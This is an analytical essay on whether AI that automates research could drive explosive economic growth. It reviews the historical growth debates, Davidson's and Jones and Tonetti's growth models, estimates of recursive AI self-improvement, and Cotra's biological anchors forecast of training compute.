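The open debate was mostly with Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had studied premodern growth as a hobby. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) tested the claim that growth had sped up in proportion to the size of the economy ever since farming began. This version of the claim, with B = 1, comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. Garfinkel found very little support for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The best-grounded datasets, some of them archaeological, were if anything slightly at odds with smooth acceleration.

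Garfinkel accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution. He sees almost no evidence that the rise continued an older trend, and thinks a one-off transition fits the facts at least as well. He also thinks Kremer's model exaggerates how much innovation contributed to premodern growth, which would weaken the loop, since ideas are half of it. A commenter on the forum version of Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* broadly agreed with Garfinkel. The commenter had worked with him and had written a master's thesis on Kremer's paper.

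Some of this carries over to Roodman, who took his ancient population figures from the same 1978 compilation as Kremer. To check how much errors in them might matter, Roodman shrank or inflated the oldest output figures by a factor of up to 2.7, and the median date moved only to 2050 or 2043. But the check moves all the old figures in the same direction, so it is a weak test for errors that make growth look too fast in one millennium and too slow in the next. On the other hand, rejecting B = 1 does not rule out Roodman's lower estimate of 0.55, and any positive B eventually leads to infinity.

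The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel in the comments. He agreed that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are very noisy, since an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 could create or remove the apparent acceleration. But he thought this removed only one piece of evidence, because growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, where the data are best. He added that a model with three separate exponential phases fits that period badly, even though it has more parameters. This is a good argument against three clean phases, but a weaker one against Garfinkel's own suggestion of a single transition spread over several centuries, which would also look like acceleration from 1500 onwards.

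The three phases come from the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2000 described history as a series of "growth modes" (foraging, farming and industry), each with a steady growth rate much faster than the one before. Karnofsky (2021) relies on Hanson in *A note on historical economic growth*, his reply to Garfinkel, published on 15 July, near the start of the series. He thinks the past is a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth but is far from confident of it. Even if the fit failed, he writes, Hanson's picture would lead to much the same conclusion. If the next jump resembles the earlier ones, the world economy could start doubling every two weeks or less within a century. Even a "slow" new mode that doubled the economy every two years would produce twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, in 40 years, making the economy about a million times larger.

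This reply is weaker than it looks, because we can't learn much about the timing or size of a third jump between modes from only two examples. Karnofsky himself writes that there are no very strong reasons to expect the modes to follow a pattern. He also chose the alternative most favourable to his conclusion. If the industrial revolution was instead a one-off, as Garfinkel suggests, we can't infer from history whether or when another will come.

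Karnofsky also answers that most mainstream growth models predict an explosion once machines can do all the work, whatever happened before 1800. He says his case would be "some amount weaker" without the historical fit. That seems an understatement, because the fit was his main evidence that the loop had ever driven growth in practice, and without it the case depends almost entirely on the models.

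### What growth models predict

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) examined those models to see whether explosive growth (over 30% a year, about ten times the present rate) might come before 2100. His colleague Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that drives growth of roughly 20–30% a year, and had estimated about an 80% chance of it by 2100. If economists had strong reasons to expect about 3% growth all century, her estimate would have to be wrong.

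Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. But annual growth in total world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and then only about 500 years to reach 3%. Davidson gives some weight to both trends. He relies more on the first for the near future, because the data are better, and more on the second for forecasts further ahead.

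Most economists who forecast output to 2100 assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, and they take the number of workers from population projections. Steady growth is therefore an assumption of these models. In models that try to explain where technology comes from, the number of researchers has grown exponentially while ideas have become harder to find, and the two effects roughly cancel. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will grow more slowly, and so should output per person.

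AI would change this by letting people turn output into more workers and researchers. Roodman illustrates the effect with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, because it amounts to building a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology doubles output again, to four. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so in the next generation it adds four units of each input, raising each from two to six. Inputs have tripled, and output rises ninefold, to 36, compared with fourfold growth in the first generation.

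The example works only if labour can grow along with everything else. It has not done so since the demographic transition, and each extra machine adds less output when there are no extra workers to run it. If AI could do the workers' jobs, a bigger economy could expand its labour supply by building more AI systems. Davidson finds that a wide range of models, including ones that economists designed to explain steady growth, predict explosive growth if AI can replace workers in this way. For people who distrust all such models, he adds that growth has risen a great deal in the past for reasons nobody fully understands, and that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another rise.

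In the Open Philanthropy website post introducing the report, he gave at least a 10% chance that AI will drive explosive growth this century. He multiplied a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that explosive growth would then follow. He also gave at least a 25% chance that growth will slow markedly, to about 1.4% a year by 2100, a rate at which the economy doubles roughly every 50 years.

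Davidson's 10% is far below Cotra's 80%. The gap is partly a matter of definition, since Davidson's figure is a minimum and Cotra counted AI that could bring about explosive growth if people used it wherever it was profitable. But Davidson would commit to only a one-in-three chance that human-level AI would actually cause explosive growth. Many of Karnofsky's readers probably took for granted that it would.

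Economists were even more sceptical. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100, and their mean forecast was 2.1%. Davidson points out that few of them specialised in such long forecasts, and that the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth and didn't mention AI. These are fair reasons to discount the survey, but it is still the clearest sign of how far the idea of explosive growth was from mainstream opinion.

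The economists who reviewed his drafts were friendlier. Benjamin Jones called the report balanced and thought-provoking. Anton Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, found it inspiring but had concerns, beginning with its framing and what he called "anthropocentric GWP". He described the answers to such questions as "necessarily tentative, speculative and uncertain". Davidson made substantial changes afterwards, often in response to Korinek's comments. The report concludes that "both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible", and neither economist was praising a prediction that growth will explode.

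### Two per cent for 8,200 years

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky argues that today's growth, which feels normal, cannot last. After 8,200 years of 2% annual growth, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. He estimates that the galaxy contains about 5 × 10^69 atoms, using a high figure for its mass and assuming that it is all hydrogen, the lightest element. Each atom would then have to support about six economies the size of today's, because nobody could have travelled beyond the galaxy by then.

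The arithmetic is right, but some readers objected that value need not depend on matter, since people can keep inventing better things to do with the same atoms. Karnofsky (2021) replied on 27 August in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a whole year of such seconds. He calculates that at 2% growth the economy would reach even that value in 9,150 years.

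Karnofsky's calculation mistakenly assumes about 3 × 10^8 seconds in a year, when there are about 3 × 10^7. The correction hardly matters, because an economy growing at 2% a year becomes ten times larger every 116 years. With the right figure, the economy reaches the same point in about 9,000 years. Karnofsky says he did not intend the argument as a mathematical proof, and it isn't one, but it makes 10,000 more years of steady growth very hard to believe.

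The argument that steady growth must end does not show when or how it will end. At 2% a year, the economy would be less than five times larger in 2100 than in 2021, which would not strain the supply of atoms. Growth could continue at that rate for centuries and then fade. Karnofsky considers stagnation, explosion and collapse as alternatives. He writes of stagnation, "I don't think that's the most likely future", because the long-run chart shows growth accelerating, and he calls an explosion "arguably" right on trend. This reasoning relies again on Roodman's curve, which has doubtful ancient data and a poor record since 1990.

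Davidson's two figures are both minimums, so they do not show that a slowdown is more likely than an explosion. But they show that Davidson, who wrote the main report on the subject, took a slowdown very seriously, which readers of the series would not easily guess. Someone who posted the report on the forum LessWrong under the same title, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, remarked on how sceptical Davidson seemed of the thesis.

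Karnofsky is more confident than Davidson in explosive growth mostly because he thinks advanced AI is more likely. If his two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100 replaces Davidson's 30% for human-level AI, the minimum chance of explosive growth rises from 10% to about 22%. Both figures assume a one-in-three chance that such AI would lead to explosive growth. That chance depends on how completely machines can replace people, since a few tasks that only humans can do might slow all the rest.

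## Whether AI that automates research would cause such growth

PASTA is supposed to restart the old loop between ideas and population, with machines in place of people. Better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can pay for the chips and electricity to run more AI systems that do research. Their research improves technology further, including the chips and the AI systems themselves.

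The roadmap on Cold Takes goes in a single step from AI systems that automate scientific and technological advancement to the claim that they "could cause explosive productivity". Davidson's report on explosive growth complicates this. PASTA automates research, but most people work in production, making goods and providing services, and the effect on growth depends heavily on whether machines can replace them too.

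### Research alone, or production as well

Davidson finds that growth probably explodes if machines can replace people in both research and production, but that replacing them in only one may not be enough. This is because of how quickly ideas get harder to find. He uses an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, based on US data, which implies that after each 1% improvement in technology, it takes 3% more research to keep technology growing at the same rate. For growth to accelerate, each 1% improvement has to lead to more than a 3% increase in research.

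- Suppose machines do the research but people still make the goods. Technology that is 1% better raises output by 1%, which pays for 1% more machines. These do about 0.9% more research (slightly less than 1%, because some inputs, such as land, do not grow). This is far short of 3%, so growth slows down.
- Suppose machines do both. Now the extra machines also produce output, which pays for more machines, and so on. In the end, technology that is 1% better leads to about 10% more machines and 9% more research. This is three times what is needed, so growth accelerates.

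The 10% follows from Davidson's assumption about land. If output is A × K^0.9, where A is technology and K is the number of machines, and K stays proportional to output, then K grows in proportion to A^10.

The economists Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed this literature, reach a similar conclusion. They write that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. This is a difficulty for the series, because Karnofsky based his definition on automating research rather than production.

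Davidson still expects fully automated research to lead to explosive growth. He finds one reply most convincing: working out how to automate a job is a kind of research, so AI researchers would soon design the machines that take over production. He also notes that ideas have become harder to find at different rates in different fields. He cites estimates that each 1% improvement in computer hardware raises the research needed to sustain progress by only about 0.2%, and each 1% improvement in machine learning software raises it by about 0.15%. A feedback loop confined to chips and AI could therefore accelerate even if the rest of the economy did not.

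These are good reasons to think PASTA would soon change production. But designing a robot is much quicker than building enough robots to replace a workforce, and until then people would have to mine the ore and build the factories.

### The last one per cent

In his essay on the weakest point in the series, Karnofsky agreed that the consequences would follow if AI could do literally everything that scientific and technological progress requires. But perhaps AI could do only 99% of it. It might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get regulatory approval. Even AI systems that could do everything people do might have to wait for the results of real-world experiments. The remaining 1% could hold back the rest, and growth might be far lower than the series implies.

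The same worry applies to the forecasts he relied on. Researchers surveyed about machines that do "every task" may have been imagining something slightly less capable, or machines that people would not trust with some jobs. Even a small difference between those machines and ones that actually do every task could change growth greatly.

Karnofsky called this "about right as stated", but replied that extreme automation need not extend to the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that build more computers in space, where energy and metal are plentiful. These could produce explosive growth in energy, materials and computing power, even if hairdressers and judges still worked as they do now. He thought that would be enough to give misaligned AI dangerous amounts of material and energy. It might also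 lead to digital people, if AI could find a way to learn about the brain much faster.

This reply fixes the problem with automating research alone, because robots that mine and manufacture would automate production too, in the part of the economy that matters most for making more machines. It also changes the prediction. A self-expanding industry of robots and solar panels could transform the world while much of what people buy improved slowly, so GDP growth might be a poor measure of whether Karnofsky was right.

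The reply does not explain how the four technologies would come to need no human help. Karnofsky admitted that he had not "spelled out" how AI could do each necessary activity quickly, or shown convincingly that it would avoid bottlenecks. He expected further work to support him, partly because so few activities would need full automation and partly because he had judged how well informed each side was in many conversations. He conceded that this was less reliable than a detailed description. Davidson had not given such an explanation either. He put the chance that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than 50%, but said he had spent very little time thinking about the issue.

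### How much a bottleneck holds back

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do all but one day of the work, which only a person can do. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes one day, so research can become at most 100 times faster. If the human part takes ten days, the limit is 10 times. The limit is also hard to reach. In the first case, AI that works 100 times as fast as people would cut the 99 days to about one, so the whole project would take about two days and research would be only about 50 times faster.

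If only 1% of research depended on human or physical steps, research could still run up to 100 times faster and fit a century of progress into a year, which would give the sceptic little support. But that share may be far larger. If a drug takes ten years to develop and five of them are spent on trials that nobody can speed up, perfect AI in every other step would only double the speed. Benjamin Jones, one of the economists who reviewed Davidson's report, made this point with an example from physics. If an AI system needed a bigger Large Hadron Collider to test its theories, the answer would take quite a while.

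Benjamin Jones had worked on the problem in a 2017 paper with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones. In their model, production requires many tasks, all of them essential. A single task that doesn't improve limits total output, however well the economy performs the others, so growth comes to depend on "what is essential but hard to improve".

Jones's favourite example is farming. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. But progress like this has made food cheap, and agriculture has shrunk from about half of US GDP to a couple of per cent. He thinks AI could repeat this pattern. Self-driving cars, for instance, would replace drivers, but a million more of them would not get anyone across town faster and might add to the traffic. He considered 30% growth "very unlikely".

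Davidson replied that growth could be very fast for a long time before such limits took hold. Some people already spend more than $1 million a year, about 100 times the world's average output per person. If AI raised everyone to that level in 18 years, growth would average about 30% a year, and this would not require exotic inventions. The comparison is useful for picturing a hundredfold gain, but rich people spend part of their money on well-located land and other people's time, which AI cannot copy.

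How tight the limit is depends on how easily people can make do with more of one thing and less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. At σ = 0 output needs every task in fixed proportions, and at σ = 1 or above no single task can cap it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for the case in between. (This is Charles Jones, writing with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti.) If machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of today's costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

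(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the formula gives the same limits as the 100-day project. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 in their main simulations, which gives much lower limits.

| Share of costs that machines cannot take over | Largest possible gain, σ = 0.5 | Largest possible gain, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times (9 years of 30% growth) | 2.7 times (4 years) |
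| 1% | 100 times (18 years) | 7.2 times (8 years) |

Every cell in the table allows several years of explosive growth, as Davidson argued, but none allows it to last. He pointed out another way around the limit. Growth could keep accelerating, even with some tasks always left to people, if machines took over half the remaining tasks in one year, two-thirds of the rest in the next, three-quarters in the year after, and so on. He did not claim that AI would advance like that.

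The formula gives small gains for the jobs AI seems likely to take first. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would add about 2% to output at σ = 0.5 and less at σ = 0.3. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, would add 50% at σ = 0.5 and less than 20% at σ = 0.3. These figures are probably too low, because the calculation leaves displaced workers idle. If they moved into jobs that machines could not do, those jobs would become less of a bottleneck. The result is also very sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.75, automating cognitive work would more than triple output.

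### Estimates from economists and AI forecasters

The same two economists simulated what happens when automation spreads over time and also speeds up research. If machines keep improving at the pace seen in US business since 1950, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than they would be at today's growth rate. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, gets close to 10% by 2040 and, unless some tasks always need people, becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

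Jones and Tonetti emphasise how slow even this explosion is. Readers of Karnofsky may find it surprisingly fast, because he gave transformative AI an even chance of arriving by 2060. Their historical analysis also supports his view of what drives growth. They calculate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the US private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then.

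Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that economists are too cautious, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come sooner than they assume. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to bottlenecks. The history of computing gives economists one good reason for caution. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Charles Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will not speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

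The most striking estimate on the other side comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and colleagues. They model how progress in one field of research helps others, and how higher output funds more research in all of them. In their simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors sends output towards infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

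The disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is also about that condition. Both teams accept that bottlenecks slow growth and that growth can explode if automation removes them fast enough. AI removes the bottlenecks within years in one simulation and over decades in the other, and neither team can observe how fast AI will remove them once it does most of the research.

Much recent work concentrates on a smaller loop, in which AI systems improve AI software. This loop needs no mines or factories, so it could start first. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, gives about a 50% chance that this loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. It puts the chance at about 65% for a loop in which AI designs better chips and about 80% for one in which AI helps to manufacture more of them. These figures are qualitative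 judgements.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examined whether the software loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that the acceleration would continue even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their calculation, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents became available, based on what AI engineers report about their own work.

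The gap matters because these percentages compound. Ten points at 9% each would make AI research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4 times at 15%. Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate rough and see evidence that the figure is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Halperin worked on both this paper and the six-year simulation. The two results are compatible because the paper describes AI research in 2026, when people still play a large part, while the simulation describes what might happen once they do not.

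Several things could still weaken the loop. AI researchers need chips to run experiments and data to train their successors, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) identifies both as possible limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that AI systems must not only get smarter but also take less computing power to run, so that the same chips can run more of them. Otherwise the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and a fixed number cannot sustain exponential growth while ideas get harder to find. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes closest to Karnofsky's worry, because it takes human checking to be the final bottleneck. Even if AI did 99% of the work, people would have to verify the results, and that last 1% would hold back the explosion.

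Even a successful software loop might not produce economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising AI code, from the broad ones that most jobs require, and point out that the narrow ones could improve rapidly with little effect on the economy.

### The position in December 2026

The best evidence that AI can do original research now comes from mathematics, where AI systems have solved major open problems. But mathematics has almost none of the bottlenecks that worried Karnofsky. Proving a theorem requires no laboratory or permit, and a computer can often check the proof.

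Research on AI itself is a closer test. According to Cunningham and colleagues, surveys and benchmarks suggest that AI is becoming more useful for finding better algorithms. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. But this progress has depended on a growing supply of computing power, so it does not show that AI could keep it going alone.

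People may also have to keep choosing what to work on. As Charles Jones points out, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of "taste" as one reason AI might help with only some parts of research. If people still have to decide which projects to pursue and which results to believe, then even an AI that can prove many theorems is some way from PASTA.

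The results in mathematics make it more plausible that PASTA will exist, but they do not confirm Karnofsky's prediction of explosive growth, because proving theorems faster is not the same as producing goods faster. Ordinary growth figures would not refute the prediction either, because he expected explosive growth only after AI could do essentially all of the research. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the first 75 years look the same whether or not machines eventually do everything.

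Better tests may come soon. If machines improve everywhere as fast as computers have, growth should be above 6% by 2030, which would be easy to see in economic statistics. The software loop might be testable even earlier, once AI companies publish how much their models contribute to research. Karnofsky's argument would be damaged most if AI did nearly all research, including choosing what to study and checking the results, and could also build and run the robots and factories, but output still grew at 2 or 3% a year.

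## How the biological anchors report works and what the summary kept

When any of this might happen depends on when AI can take over research, and Karnofsky takes his dates mainly from Cotra's biological anchors report. Cotra splits the question into how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods and what year someone could afford it.

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train it by having it attempt a task repeatedly and adjusting the parameters a little each time. The total arithmetic this takes is the training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

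Nobody has trained a transformative model, so nobody knows how much compute training one would take. Since the human brain can do science, Cotra uses facts about the brain, the genome and evolution as starting points, or "anchors", for estimating that amount.

### How fast the brain computes

Most of the anchors start from Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, which he summarises in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. He consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough to do anything a brain can do, given the right software.

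He relies most on counting the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (the connections between neurons), and he thinks each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. He allows 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

Carlsmith checked this range in other ways. He compared image-recognition software with the part of the brain that handles vision, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and got at most about 3 × 10^17. His estimates based on software that imitates the retina were higher, between 10^16 and 10^20, but he was very unsure of them. He also considered the brain's energy use, which is about 20 watts. Physics limits an ideal computer with that much power to about 7 × 10^21 ordinary operations a second, though this is not a strict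 ceiling because the brain might not work by anything like ordinary operations.

He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He warned that experts disagree and that his own training is in philosophy, not neuroscience.

By this estimate, hardware had already matched the brain's computing power. In 2020 a $10,000 graphics chip could do up to 10^14 FLOP per second, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10^17. But training a model takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took a billion times as many to train.

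### From running a model to training one

Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second, and she assumes that a transformative model would need 10^16, ten times as much. The factor of ten is her judgement of how much worse 2020 designs were than evolution's. For comparison, her adviser Paul Christiano had looked briefly at other technologies and found that human inventions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts.

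Her formula for training compute is

F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to do what a person does in one second. The model needs K × P^α data points in training, where P is its number of parameters and each data point is a separate piece of useful feedback. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds each data point takes.

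To estimate P, Cotra looks at existing networks, which perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. A model that keeps pace with a person might process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. (People speak about 2.5 words a second, for instance.) Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. She settles on about 30, so a model with F = 10^16 has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, which is close to the number of synapses in the brain.

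Larger models also need more data. Cotra models the number of data points needed as KP^α, where P is the number of parameters. She uses a central value of 0.8 for α, and 1,700 for K in a worked example. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs about six times as much data (10^0.8). Each data point also takes ten times as much computation to process, so training takes about 60 times as much computation overall.

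Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. It is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better. The horizon is very short for a model that predicts the next word of a text, because each prediction can be checked almost at once. If a model spends a few subjective years writing a novel and a person judges only the finished book, the horizon is those few years.

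A long task can still have a short horizon. A game of Dota, a team battle game, takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI trained a very strong AI player with a horizon of about two minutes. The player's fast fighting made up for its mediocre strategy. Cotra thinks short-horizon training could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the valuable work people do, including much customer service and routine office work, but she doubts this would be transformative.

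Her doubt comes from how slowly AI systems learn. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of the video game StarCraft, while human professionals need a few years. A model that automated research would have to pick up unfamiliar ideas about as efficiently as people do. Cotra expects researchers to use ordinary training to find a model that has a better learning method inside it, which is called meta-learning, rather than design that method by hand. Evolution improved our ancestors' ability to learn in a similar way, and each test of whether one animal learned better than another may have taken a whole generation. By analogy, the horizon could be months or years.

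There are also reasons to expect a much shorter horizon. Trainers can reward steps that are likely to lead to success later, much as adults praise a child for brushing their teeth. Long chains of reasoning might consist of short steps that a model can learn separately. Some researchers told Cotra that most of the difficulty may lie in learning to predict what comes next, which has a very short horizon.

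Cotra uses a toy calculation to show how much the average horizon depends on the way training data is split among skills. Suppose some share of the data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same share of what is left goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. With a share of 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes; with 20%, it is 4.4 years, more than 100,000 times as long.

She also tries the formula on something simpler, a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person does. She assumes a size between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 10^11 operations a second and 3 billion parameters, and a horizon of one hour:

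10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 = about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Cotra's text gives the number of parameters as 10^11, but her answer is the one for 3 billion. At her 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, this model would cost about $200 million, and she is not surprised that nobody had paid that much to win at video games. The test is weak because it could only show that the formula was consistent with observations so far.

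### The six anchors and their weights

Cotra divides the possible horizons into three ranges and treats each as a separate anchor. The short range runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium range from there to about 12 days, and the long range up to 32 years. She bases three more anchors on other facts from biology.

- The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds (32 years), this comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplies it by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because AI systems need much more experience than people and partly because evolution gives babies a head start.
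- The genome anchor keeps the formula and a horizon of 1 to 32 years, but sets the number of parameters to 750 million, the number of bytes of information in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through small genomes, which then built large brains.
- The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra multiplies 10^16 seconds by 10^25 FLOP per second, a figure based on a population of 10^21 animals with brains about as simple as a nematode worm's.

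Each weight is Cotra's probability that an anchor describes the minimum computation needed, with 2020 methods and a few years of effort. The costs are based on her price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cost at 2020 prices | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | $100 billion | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | $100 trillion | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | $30,000 trillion | 10% |
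| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | $300,000 trillion | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | $1 billion trillion | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | $1 trillion trillion | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor's median was 10^27 FLOP before Cotra's correction. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million to train. Cotra argues that if a transformative model were nearly that cheap, some company would already have built one, or at least made a great deal of money from something close to it. She therefore rules out anything below 10^23 FLOP and partly discounts everything from there to 10^27. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely affects the others.

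She doubts the genome anchor for a similar reason. If the number of parameters could be that small, the video-game learner would have cost only about $2 million, and someone would probably have built it.

At the high end of the compute estimates, she estimates that training AlphaStar used less computation than one second of evolution. If researchers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish-like animals with neurons. She therefore gives only a 10% chance that even the evolution anchor is too low, and assumes that in that case transformative AI will not arrive this century.

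These arguments are sensible, but they don't determine the weights. Cotra writes that the last row could defensibly be 25%. She gives an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor or something requiring less compute would be enough, but says she can see how someone else might put it at one in three.

### From computation to a year

The report then covers what developers will be able to afford. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out Cotra's three main forecasts and Cotra's reasons for them.

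Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. It had fallen more slowly than that between 2008 and 2018 but faster over the longer run, and she expected a one-off gain from chips designed for AI. She had not interviewed any hardware experts, and thought the forecast much less reliable after about 2040.

Better algorithms reduce the amount of computation needed. Researchers had found that matching an image classifier from 2012 took 44 times less computation by 2019, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra slowed this to between 2 and 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Her reason was that many people compete to improve image classifiers, while nobody can directly measure progress on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She had spent less time on this forecast than on any other main part of the model. (The 2026 retrospective *What Happened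 With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the model's later error to it.)

Cotra expects a single training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion by 2040. She bases the later figure on how much cash the big technology companies had and how much they could borrow. She then expects spending to level off eventually at 1% of the largest country's GDP, a ceiling based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

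The medium-horizon anchor shows how the pieces fit together. The brain's 10^15 FLOP per second becomes 10^16 for the model, which implies 3 × 10^14 parameters and, by the formula, about 6.5 × 10^14 data points. The median horizon is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. Multiplying gives

10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14 = about 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

Cotra's median is 3 × 10^34, about seven times lower. She combined ranges of values instead of single ones, so the two figures need not match, and a factor of seven is small for this subject. The table starts from her figure and assumes that better algorithms halve the requirement every three years from 2020. For simplicity, it also assumes that spending stops growing in 2040.

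| Year | FLOP per dollar | Spending on one training run | FLOP it buys | FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^33 |
| 2040 | 3 × 10^19 | $100 billion | 3 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^32 |
| 2045 | 10^20 | $100 billion | 10^31 | 9 × 10^31 |
| 2050 | 4 × 10^20 | $100 billion | 4 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

The model becomes affordable in about 2049. If spending keeps growing after 2040, as Cotra assumes, the date is two or three years earlier. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two years instead of every three, the date is 2044.

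On these assumptions, a model that needs ten times as much computation becomes affordable only four or five years later, so even enormous uncertainty about computation can give a usable range of dates. The long-horizon anchor requires ten million times as much computation as the short-horizon one, but the method gives about 2036 for the short horizon and 2065 for the long. The later date is probably too early, because Cotra expects hardware improvements to level off. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation shifts the date about as much. The medium-horizon date moves to the mid-2030s if the brain performs 10^13 FLOP per second, and to the mid-2060s if it performs 10^17.

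Cotra's full model gives about an 8% chance that enough computation will be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She put her own median date for transformative AI at 2050. The medium-horizon anchor alone gives a very similar date, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that removing all the other anchors barely changes the model's estimates. The other anchors mostly affect how uncertain the forecast is.

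### What lay readers got

Karnofsky condensed all this into a post that takes about 20 minutes to read and contains no formula. In the post, training cost depends on "model size" and "task type", and transformative AI arrives when AI companies can afford to train a big enough model on hard enough tasks.

Karnofsky explains model size by comparing a network to a digital brain, with parameters in place of synapses. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and he says a transformative model would need to be about ten times the size of a human brain. In Cotra's report, the factor of ten applies to operations per second, and her median model has only about three parameters for every synapse in a human brain. The simplification matters little, because using his larger number in her formula would raise the data requirement less than threefold and delay the result by about two years.

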